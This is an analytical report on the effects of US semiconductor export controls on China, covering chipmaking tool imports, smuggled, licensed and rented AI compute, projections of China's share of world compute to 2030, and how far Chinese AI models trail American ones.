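The tool controls can speed up Chinese chipmaking by prompting factories to buy foreign machines while they still can. Bonnet and colleagues compared monthly trade in controlled products with trade in unaffected products and destinations from 2017 to August 2024. The controls cut American chip exports to China by about 21 percent, but American exports of chipmaking tools did not fall significantly. Tool exports to China from the other main producers rose by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year. They rose by 139 percent from the European Union and 65 percent from Japan.

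The rise was largest after the rules of late 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan were adopting their own restrictions. Chinese buyers were probably trying to buy before those restrictions took effect. The chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors in July 2024 that Chinese factories had bought more machines than they could quickly put to use. A surge like this takes orders away from Chinese toolmakers, which delays the replacement of foreign tools with Chinese ones, but it gives Chinese factories more capacity to make chips.

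The trade figures cover all kinds of tools, and many of the machines went into making ordinary chips. But *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that China's several hundred older DUV machines will almost certainly print millions of advanced dies for AI chips in 2026. This is consistent with the wafer calculation in the previous section, even at fairly low yields. Part of China's current output therefore exists because the United States and its allies allowed DUV sales for years after signalling that they might stop them. A complete ban without warning would have allowed less of this output.

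### American firms' sales and research

China could also catch up if the controls leave American companies with less money and slow them down. So far the companies most exposed to China have done well. According to CSIS, the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their sales in China faster than in the rest of the world every year between 2016 and 2024. Much of this growth was probably stockpiling, which reduces future sales.

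Much of the growth also came from factories outside the United States. In 2016 the three companies sold about 1.1 times as much chipmaking equipment in China as the United States exported there. By 2024 they sold 3.1 times as much. Industry sources told CSIS that the companies had initially moved shipments abroad to stay outside the early rules. The controls thus did not keep the machines from China and led to the loss of American jobs.

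CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study of thirty firms, found no harm to innovation. The firms affected by the October 2022 controls increased their research spending and patenting more than the others did. But the affected firms were often the ones benefiting from the AI boom, and those sales could have hidden harm from the controls.

The New York Fed paper by Crosignani and colleagues tried to remove such effects by comparing affected suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. After the US added one of their customers to a control list, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 7.1 percent. Their combined market value fell by about $130 billion. The paper found no robust effect on capital spending and no evidence that the suppliers replaced their lost Chinese customers within three years. Its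 sample covers many industries and mostly the years before the AI boom, so the results may apply better to toolmakers in a slump than to Nvidia today.

Opponents of the controls often cite much larger figures. The think tank ITIF, which wants the controls kept to a minimum, estimated in 2025 that a complete break with China, which has not happened, would reduce American chip firms' sales by $77 billion in the first year and cut the industry's research spending by 24 percent. In that model, only about $9 billion of the lost sales go to Chinese firms, while companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan gain most of the rest. Huawei would probably take a larger share of lost AI chip sales, because no Korean or European company sells a close substitute for Nvidia's chips.

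### Older embargoes

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs? (2026)* argues that export controls have seldom stopped technology from spreading in the long run, and that history gives little reason to expect a lasting gap in chip performance. However, controls could still delay a technology by ten years even if it eventually spreads.

Some older cases suggest that cutting a country off from trade can speed up its industrial development. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade disrupted France's trade with Britain, and French mills adopted mechanised cotton spinning sooner, with lasting effects on their regions. In 2010, China cut its export quotas for rare earths, and industries elsewhere that used them responded with new inventions and other sources of supply. Liu and colleagues cite both cases to support their findings.

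Cotton spinning resembles the chip ban more than the tool ban. French mills lost a foreign competitor in their home market, much as Huawei did with Nvidia, and they could obtain working machines. Rare earths exist in many countries, and people outside China also knew how to process them. EUV machines are much harder to replace, because even ASML depends on specialised suppliers in several countries to build them. The cases are therefore better evidence that the controls will speed up China's progress in chips and ordinary tools than that they will speed up its development of EUV machines.

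### How large an acceleration the evidence supports

An Asia Society essay argues that critics overstate both the pace and the quality of Chinese substitution. It says China had pursued self-sufficiency since 2014, wasting billions, and that the controls' added effect was to force Chinese firms to use worse chips during a critical window for AI. The essay mainly criticizes Triolo, who is also affiliated with Asia Society. It says he would lift the controls on memory chips and let China buy everything below the absolute frontier.

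The two sides are partly describing the same process, in which Chinese labs lose time working with Huawei's chips but improve its software. The essay shows that Chinese chips are still expensive and scarce, which suggests the controls have helped China's chip industry only a little so far. It doesn't show how much worse those chips would be if Chinese labs had kept buying from Nvidia.

A rough estimate is possible for research spending. Suppose the recent controls raised Chinese toolmakers' research budgets by 49 percent, the effect Liu and colleagues found for the 2007 rule. How much time that saves depends on how fast the budgets were growing anyway. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, increased its revenue by 30 percent in the first half of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. If research budgets would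 have grown at that rate without the controls:

years gained = ln(1.49) ÷ ln(1.30) = about 1.5

At 20 percent growth the gain would be about 2.2 years. This estimate could be too high because Chinese toolmakers already had generous state funding and the 2022 rules also took foreign parts and expertise away from them. It could be too low because the recent controls are much broader than the 2007 rule and have brought Chinese toolmakers customers as well as research money.

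The evidence therefore suggests a speedup of perhaps one to two years in etching, deposition and other tools that Chinese firms were already learning to make. The controls may have sped up Huawei's chip design and software by a similar amount, but nobody has measured this, and the shortage of memory and good wafers prevents any such gain from yielding many more chips for now. In advanced manufacturing, the controls have more likely caused a delay. SMIC still has no EUV machines seven years after the Netherlands stopped their export, and Huawei's AI chips have not recovered the position they had on paper in 2019. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* also concludes that the tool restrictions have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking capability.

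A head start of a year or two in tools and software will matter most once China can make advanced chips in volume. If that happens in the mid-2030s, the controls could still leave China slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The larger backfire that some critics predict would require either gains several times what these studies suggest or China finding a way around EUV much sooner than most forecasters expect.

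## Stockpiles, smuggling, licensed sales and rented computing power

Until Chinese factories can make advanced chips in volume, Chinese AI companies will depend on foreign ones. They bought many before the rules took effect, and have since bought more under American licences or from smugglers. They also rent chips in data centres abroad. All of this weakens the chip ban, but for different lengths of time. A lithography machine bought in 2022 may still be used to make chips in 2040, whereas a chip bought that year is already old.

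Estimates of China's total compute vary a good deal. In April 2026, two writers working separately both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, counted the chips China had obtained by every route. The other estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, but warned ChinaTalk readers that errors in the two estimates might happen to cancel out. By autumn, the Institute for Progress (IFP) put the total at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

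### Buying chips before a ban

Officials often argue over a new control for months, which gives Chinese buyers time to stock up. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology broadcast, relays a claim that more than a million H20s reached China in 2024. It adds that Chinese companies ordered another 1.3 million shortly before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. The summary is a weak source, but its figure for those orders matches City Journal's.

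A million H20s have the total processing performance (TPP) of about 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million, so they helped Chinese companies much more with running models than with training them.

A company can keep training AI models on stockpiled chips for a few years. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that DeepSeek bought enough Nvidia chips before the bans to keep training in China in 2025, when Alibaba and ByteDance were moving their training abroad. But the Institute for Progress finds that AI chips have stayed in use for training leading models for only about four years. If that pattern holds, the chips DeepSeek bought in 2022 and 2023 are now reaching the end of their useful life for training leading models.

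A stockpile loses value much sooner than that if everyone else keeps buying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country buys 1 million H100-equivalents just before a ban, when the world has 10 million. The world's stock then doubles every year, which is close to the growth IFP expects for China alone in 2027. After t years the stockpile's share of the world's compute is

share = 1 ÷ (10 × 2^t)

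so it halves every year. The table compares this with a second purchase, of chipmaking machines that can turn out 300,000 H100-equivalents a year. At a 35 percent yield, that would take about 2,700 wafers a month, a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity.

| Years after the ban | World stock | Stockpiled chips, share of world | Chips made on the machines so far | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
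| 0 | 10 million | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 million | 5% | 0.3 million | 1.5% |
| 2 | 40 million | 2.5% | 0.6 million | 1.5% |
| 3 | 80 million | 1.3% | 0.9 million | 1.1% |
| 4 | 160 million | 0.6% | 1.2 million | 0.8% |

In the fourth year, the chipmaking machines overtake the stockpiled chips. Soon afterwards those chips are scrap, while the machines can keep making new ones, and better ones if chip designs improve. The machines' share of world compute also shrinks as long as the world's stock keeps doubling, so they matter most if that growth slows. It probably has to slow within a decade or two, because ten more doublings would multiply the stock by about a thousand.

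### Machines, dies and memory

China bought foreign chipmaking machines in bulk before the Dutch and Japanese restrictions. These machines need spare parts and servicing, some of it from foreign engineers, so the United States and its allies could still make them less useful by withholding both. They cannot do the same to chips already in Chinese data centres.

Huawei also built up stocks of parts. If Epoch AI's and the Commerce Department's estimates for 2025 are both right, roughly 600,000 of Huawei's AI chips used TSMC dies. Those chips would contain roughly 600,000 to 1.2 million dies, because some Ascend chips use one die and others use two.

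Huawei still benefits from foreign memory. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 implies that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips would use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Those chips would provide roughly 0.38 million of Huawei's 0.88 million H100-equivalents of computing power, or more than 40 percent.

Huawei can use each stockpiled memory stack only once, so the stockpile will run out unless smugglers replenish it. Huawei would then depend on CXMT, and only a fifth of the HBM3 CXMT makes is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

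### Smuggled chips

Analysts have to estimate smuggling from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the chips that appeared in indictments and investigative reporting and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which includes undetected smuggling, is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The median would be about a third of China's compute at the time, but less than 3 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. Such leaks are hard to stop because BIS could track 97 percent of Nvidia's output and still miss a quantity that matters to China.

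Prosecutions reveal only a small part of total chip smuggling. One network prosecuted in the United States smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of chips, according to 80,000 Hours. At $20,000 a chip, that is about 8,000 chips, or around 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total.

Trade records suggest larger amounts. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but countries also classify goods differently and may leave out goods that only pass through their ports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data and concluded that restricted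 Nvidia chips are still reaching China. One importer in the study, already under American scrutiny, had brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips, though some of them may never have gone to China.

Nvidia has called claims of smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence of it, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. But it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after the Commerce Department asked for records of those sales, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

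Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries. IFP still attributes about a fifth of China's compute in 2026 to smuggled chips, which would be roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents.

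### Licensed sales

Washington approved far more chips than China received. *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article published in the Hindustan Times, reports that the US approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips. That fits the reported limits on H200 licences. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the limit at 75,000 chips per customer, and James puts it at about 100,000, so ten approved buyers could have been allowed between 750,000 and a million.

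H200 deliveries were probably well below 200,000, the limit Beijing was reportedly considering in July. Even 200,000 would add only about 4 percent to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in IFP's estimate, while 900,000 would add about 20 percent. Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them into the mainland if the shortage gets worse.

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without a decision, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Those chips would have provided about as much compute as Chinese companies now rent abroad.

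### Renting abroad

Before the November 2026 rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the rental of chips abroad by Chinese companies as neither secret nor illegal, though BIS now disputes its legality. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, equivalent in performance to about 35,000 H100s. The whole rented pool is about 30 times the size of that deal. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

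IFP produced the most widely quoted estimate. It added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, and then calculated how much of the total was rented:

- 2026: 1.0 million ÷ 4.6 million = 22 percent
- End of 2027: 2.8 million ÷ 8.8 million = 32 percent

Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* repeats these shares as a quarter and a third. IFP wants tighter limits on cloud access, so it has some interest in a high number. It made the forecast before the November rule came out, and its 2027 figure will be too high if BIS enforces the rule.

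Other estimates support the figure of about a million better than they support the percentages. In April, ChinaTalk thought that renting provided more than a third of China's compute, which is about a million if the 2.8 million included rented chips. In November, using a new model, ChinaTalk put the rented pool at about 1.2 million but its share at only a fifth, because it now thought China had more chips of other kinds. The May post gave a wide range for the rented amount, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the actual amount probably near the low end.

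Renting provides a larger share of the compute for training, because the most advanced models need thousands of chips in one place and rented chips are in much bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that renting provides a third of the compute China could use to train such models. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where three sites hold 94 percent of it. These links are partly guesses, because data centres rarely name their customers.

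Distance turned out to be a small obstacle to training models on rented chips abroad. ChinaTalk suggested in the spring that delays on the connection would prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, but a reader's comment disputed this, probably correctly. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, but they are all in the same building, so only the training data and the finished model have to travel between countries. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with the data on hard drives in their suitcases, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. The reader thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

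Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. ChinaTalk describes his evidence as "fingerprints" of Blackwell in six models. He must have relied on indirect signs, because a model's weights don't record which chips trained it, and nobody appears to have confirmed his claim. It is plausible, since Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells and industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that some clusters inside China contain smuggled ones. Even if he is right, his evidence doesn't show whether a lab rented the chips or smuggled them.

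IFP's forecast gives a rough idea of what the November rule could achieve. If China lost all 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, it would have 6.0 million instead of 8.8 million, a setback of about seven months at the forecast's growth rate.

ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would delay China by six months, using a model that counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In that model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops delay China by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so the six-month estimate seems to be based on the rule stopping only about half. The exemption for recommendation systems could weaken the rule, because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, though ChinaTalk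 expects BIS to clarify this.

Chinese companies are already reporting delays. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model was due in November and may not appear until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. The rule gave existing suppliers until February 2027 to get a licence, so it can't be the main reason a model due in November was delayed. American labs had also been blocking distillation, and Chinese labs were already short of chips before the rule. Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers in July.

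### Which leaks matter on which timeline

| Channel | Best estimate | How long it helps China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales | More than 1 million in 2024, or 150,000 H100-equivalents by TPP | Until the late 2020s, mostly for running models |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | About four years per chip for training |
| H200 sales | Probably under 200,000 | Until about 2028 for training |
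| Rented compute | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Until contracts end or Washington enforces its rule |
| Foreign memory in Ascend chips | About 0.38 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Until the stock runs out |
| Foreign chipmaking machines | About $11 billion a year of extra imports | Decades, with parts and servicing |

For someone who expects transformative AI in 2028, nearly all the compute that matters is in the rows for chips and renting. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates in *Recursive Self-Denial* that if Washington closed off remote access, smuggling and H200 sales, the 2027 American lead in total compute would rise from 6-fold to 12-fold, leaving China with half the compute it would otherwise have. This is why Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues that the United States has only a limited time to shape the competition, puts so much weight on closing loopholes.

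By 2030 China's own factories matter more. In Rhodium Group's scenario with strict enforcement, the American lead is 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows quickly. In its looser scenario, where Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud companies, the lead is 5-fold with slow growth and 3-fold with fast growth. So the leaks make a large difference in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, and a smaller one if it grows quickly.

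After that, the chips that China smuggled or bought in the mid-2020s will add little to its computing power, while the DUV machines it imported in 2023 and 2024 could still be making new ones. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2040 therefore has little reason to worry about a million rented H100s and more reason to care about who services those machines. Renting may even suit them, since it leaves no chips in China and gives Chinese labs less reason to buy from Huawei, and Washington may be able to end it by making the supplier stop.

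## China's share of the world's AI computing power to 2030

Judging how much the leaks in the controls matter requires comparing China's compute with everyone else's. This is hard because analysts count China's compute in several ways and get quite different shares for the same year.

### Location, ownership and use

The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of rented compute was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, the chips count toward Malaysia's share by location, the United States' share by ownership and China's share by use.

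According to the latest figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (27 October 2026), about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese ownership figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

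ChinaTalk estimated that all the compute China could use amounts to about 14 percent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. Its itemised count shows that estimates of China's share differ mostly because they use different definitions.

| Compute counted, around the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally, plus Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
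| The same, plus smuggled chips and those of smaller Chinese makers | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The same, plus compute rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The totals of 6 and 9 percent are close to Epoch AI's separate figures for ownership and location. The 14 percent figure is much less certain. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 to 24 percent of the world's stock.

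Smuggling accounts for a good part of the difference between ownership and location, and it grew quickly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent (range 1 to 40 percent) of the training compute China acquired in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they made up roughly a third of all the compute in China by the end of 2025.

Chinese figures provide a rough check on the table. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official count of 788 exaflops (a measure of operations per second) in June 2025, or about 0.8 million H100s. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025. If both counts use 16-bit numbers, that is about 1.6 million H100s, close to the table's 1.82 million. The market research firm IDC had forecast only 1,037 exaflops by then, so either Chinese data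 centres grew much faster than expected or the forecast and the speech's total include different machines.

China's share has probably been falling. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that China's share by ownership had decreased over time. An older Epoch AI estimate that Tao cites gave China about 15 percent of the world's compute, and the latest figure is about 10 percent. Part of that drop may come from a change of method, since the newer figure draws on customs records.

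China's share also looks larger when measured by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic performance, which H100-equivalents measure. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2028, if it uses only Chinese memory, to be about 1 percent of Nvidia's by arithmetic performance but 3.2 percent by bandwidth.

### Published forecasts

Most forecasters predict Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's, or China's stock of chips, rather than China's share of the world's compute. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written after the Trump administration announced H200 sales in December 2025, is the clearest example of the first approach. He multiplied the performance of each company's planned chips by the number it might make. In his median case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, and in his generous case it makes twice as many. Nvidia's output grows by half each year. Huawei's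 output then falls to 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, or 2 percent in the generous case.

McGuire also estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute that year than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Fewer than 200,000 probably arrived, largely because Beijing held back imports. Forecasting China's compute therefore requires predicting the decisions of the US and Chinese governments as well as factory output.

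| Forecaster | When | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, via Tao | 2025, before the H200 decision | Extends the Chinese count of exaflops | 2,782 exaflops in 2028, or about 2.8 million H100s |
| McGuire | After the H200 decision, before the November 2026 rule | Chip performance times assumed output | Huawei makes 1 to 2 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2027 |
| Institute for Progress (IFP), via Feith | By June 2026, before the November rule | Compares American and Huawei production | Huawei makes 1 to 2 percent of American compute in 2026 |
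| Epoch AI | September 2026, before the November rule | Converts memory supply into finished chips | Huawei makes about 1 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2028, and 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if memory grows very fast |
| IFP | Autumn 2026, before the November rule | Adds up domestic, imported, smuggled and rented compute | 8.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 |
| Rhodium Group | After the H200 decision | Varies enforcement and Chinese production | American lead of 3-fold to 17-fold in 2030 |

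IDC's forecast for 2028 already looks too low, because IFP estimates that China will have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents within its borders by the end of 2026.

### A projection to 2030

To estimate China's share, we first project the world total from the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grows at the same rate, it will reach 50 million at the end of 2026, which would require sales of 30 million during the year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to supply 23 million of these.

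Suppose sales then double each year until 2028, close to Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia, and grow by 50% a year after that. Growth probably has to slow at some point, because AI infrastructure spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. On these assumptions, the world's stock would be 110 million in 2027, 230 million in 2028, 410 million in 2029 and 680 million in 2030.

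China starts with IFP's 4.6 million for the end of 2026, including a million rented abroad, or about 9 percent of the world's stock. The remaining inputs are assumptions:

- **Chinese factories.** All Chinese makers together produce 1 million H100-equivalents in 2027, 1.5 million in 2028, 3 million in 2029 and 6 million in 2030. That last figure is half the bottom of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei. With fast growth they produce 2, 5, 10 and 20 million, ending a little above the top of that range.
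- **Smuggling.** Another 0.3 million arrive each year.
- **Renting.** The November 2026 rule stops half of it, so 0.5 million remain. Without enforcement, the rented pool reaches IFP's forecast of 2.8 million in 2027 and then keeps the same share of the world's stock, about 2.5 percent.
- **Licensed sales.** Nvidia sells China either nothing or 4.5 million H200s a year from 2027, which is McGuire's figure for that year.

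With tight controls, slow factories and no licensed sales, the sum for 2028 is

3.6 + 1.0 + 1.5 + (2 × 0.3) + 0.5 = 7.2 million, and 7.2 ÷ 230 = 3.1 percent

The other columns change one input at a time. Amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| End of | World stock | Tight controls | Licensed H200 sales | Renting without enforcement | Fast domestic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 4.6 (9.2%) | 4.6 (9.2%) | 4.6 (9.2%) | 4.6 (9.2%) |
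| 2027 | 110 | 5.4 (4.9%) | 9.9 (9.0%) | 7.7 (7.0%) | 6.4 (5.8%) |
| 2028 | 230 | 7.2 (3.1%) | 16.2 (7.0%) | 12.6 (5.5%) | 11.7 (5.1%) |
| 2029 | 410 | 10.5 (2.6%) | 24.0 (5.9%) | 20.4 (5.0%) | 22.0 (5.4%) |
| 2030 | 680 | 16.8 (2.5%) | 34.8 (5.1%) | 33.6 (4.9%) | 42.3 (6.2%) |

China's compute grows every year in every column, but its share falls well below 9 percent because the rest of the world buys so much more. Licensed sales make the biggest difference through 2029. In 2027 they nearly double China's share, while even fast-growing factories have had little time to contribute. By 2030 the factories matter most. Renting catches up with licensed sales over time because a data centre in Johor can install each new generation of Nvidia chips, whereas the H200 sold under licence does not improve.

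Loosening all three together gives China about 77 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 11 percent of the world total. Rhodium Group expects a larger Chinese share. If the United States kept its 72 percent of the world's compute, China would have about 4 percent with a 17-fold American lead and 24 percent with a 3-fold lead. Rhodium must therefore expect Chinese production to grow faster than in this table, or American purchases to grow more slowly.

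China's share depends about as much on American purchases as on Chinese factories. If world sales stopped growing after 2028, the world's stock in 2030 would be 470 million, and with fast domestic growth China's share would be 9 percent instead of 6. If sales kept doubling, the stock would be 950 million and the share 4.5 percent. A slump in American spending is most likely if AI disappoints and transformative AI is further off. China's share would then be higher in the period when people with long timelines expect the contest to be decided.

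Smuggled memory could also push China's share above the projection. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers can provide. Huawei would then make about 11 million H100-equivalents that year instead of 1 million, which would add about 4 percentage points to China's share. But Epoch AI calls smuggling that much memory, worth over $40 billion, implausible.

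The scenario in the licensed-sales column now looks unlikely for 2027. Nvidia has stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation to China, and White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett has said that sales of the next generation will face stricter procedures, according to Global Times.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail US models by an average of seven months still seems about right. A more recent Epoch AI comparison, reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), puts Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

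*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, calls this a backward-looking gap, which measures how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to match today's leader. The two can differ a lot. If Chinese labs lost half their compute tomorrow, their existing models would be no further behind, but the time they need to catch up would immediately increase. The backward-looking gap also fluctuates because labs release models months apart.

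In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the best American model on sale, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times. A month later Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was already comparable to Fable. McGuire disputed this in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments. He agreed, however, that K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model.

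The gap may now be growing. According to Global Times, CNBC reported in November 2026 that tighter access to Nvidia chips and the crackdown on distillation could widen it through 2027. Ahmed says a gap of three to six months could grow to about nine. Chan told Lin that blocking distillation slows the refinement of existing models almost immediately, while losing rented compute acts more slowly, mainly by affecting the large training runs behind the next flagship model.

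Moonshot's schedule shows how such a delay lengthens the lag. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, and a person familiar with the company thinks K4 could slip to the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If a company releases a major model every six months, its newest model is on average three months old. If it releases one a year, the average is six months. Even if each model were as close to the frontier on release day as before, the average lag would grow by about three months, from six or seven to nine or ten, which is close to Ahmed's figure.

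Chinese developers have ways to lessen the effects of limited computing power. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters (weights), and released GLM-5.4 instead. GLM-5.4 builds on a model a quarter of that size, and the company claims it performs as well as much larger ones. Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Singh, after failing to do the same with R2. Technology commentator Xiang Ligang told Global Times that the gap between the best models could last "for quite some time", but that China could do as well or better at making practical AI cheap.

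### Why a large compute gap has meant a lag of months

The main reason is that capability rises slowly with compute. On IFP's curve, each doubling of the compute gap adds a little over three months to the lead, so even with a 16-fold gap the predicted lead is only about 13 months. If China's share fell from 9.2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2030, as projected above, its labs would lose a little under two doublings relative to the rest of the world and fall about six months further behind. With licensed sales of 18 million H200s over four years, they would fall about three months further behind, so the sales would reduce the added lag by roughly three months.

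This assumes that Chinese labs' compute tracks the national total, which need not be true. Much of the world's compute does not go to the leading labs. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expected American labs to lead by only three to six months with five times China's compute, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies. The group also estimated that Chinese companies spent about four times less on AI chips in 2025 and paid about 60 percent more for the same compute than they would without the controls. Together those figures imply a roughly sixfold gap in the compute purchased.

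IFP's 16-fold gap between leading labs is much wider than that. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, so Chinese labs are less protected than they used to be by American chips being divided among many companies. Individual sites differ by a similar factor. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

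Chinese labs also save compute by following the leading labs. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream, and uses the term for much more than distillation. The leading labs pay a premium for the newest training data and practice environments, and sellers often offer the same material for much less a few months later. A lab that waits can spend the savings on chips. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, but a customer who uses Claude to write software can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, because most of that happens on the customer's own machine. A Chinese lab can train on that record and check the code itself. This may be why Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming.

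Sources disagree about how much all this helps Chinese labs. IFP credits distillation with recovering about half of the 13 months, and ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole recovers somewhat more. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the effect is oversold, and that data from the best American models gives a new reasoning model a good start but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. If that is right, the crackdown will slow Chinese labs less than Reuters' sources suggest, and part of the 13 months would need another explanation, such as better algorithms or a compute gap that matters less than IFP's curve implies.

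Huang credits better algorithms, but Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, asks why AI companies pay Nvidia enough to earn it $120 billion a year in profit if slower, cheaper chips would do as well. High prices show that buyers value the best chips highly, but part of that value comes from serving customers at lower cost, so the prices don't prove that a lab with fewer chips will have a worse model.

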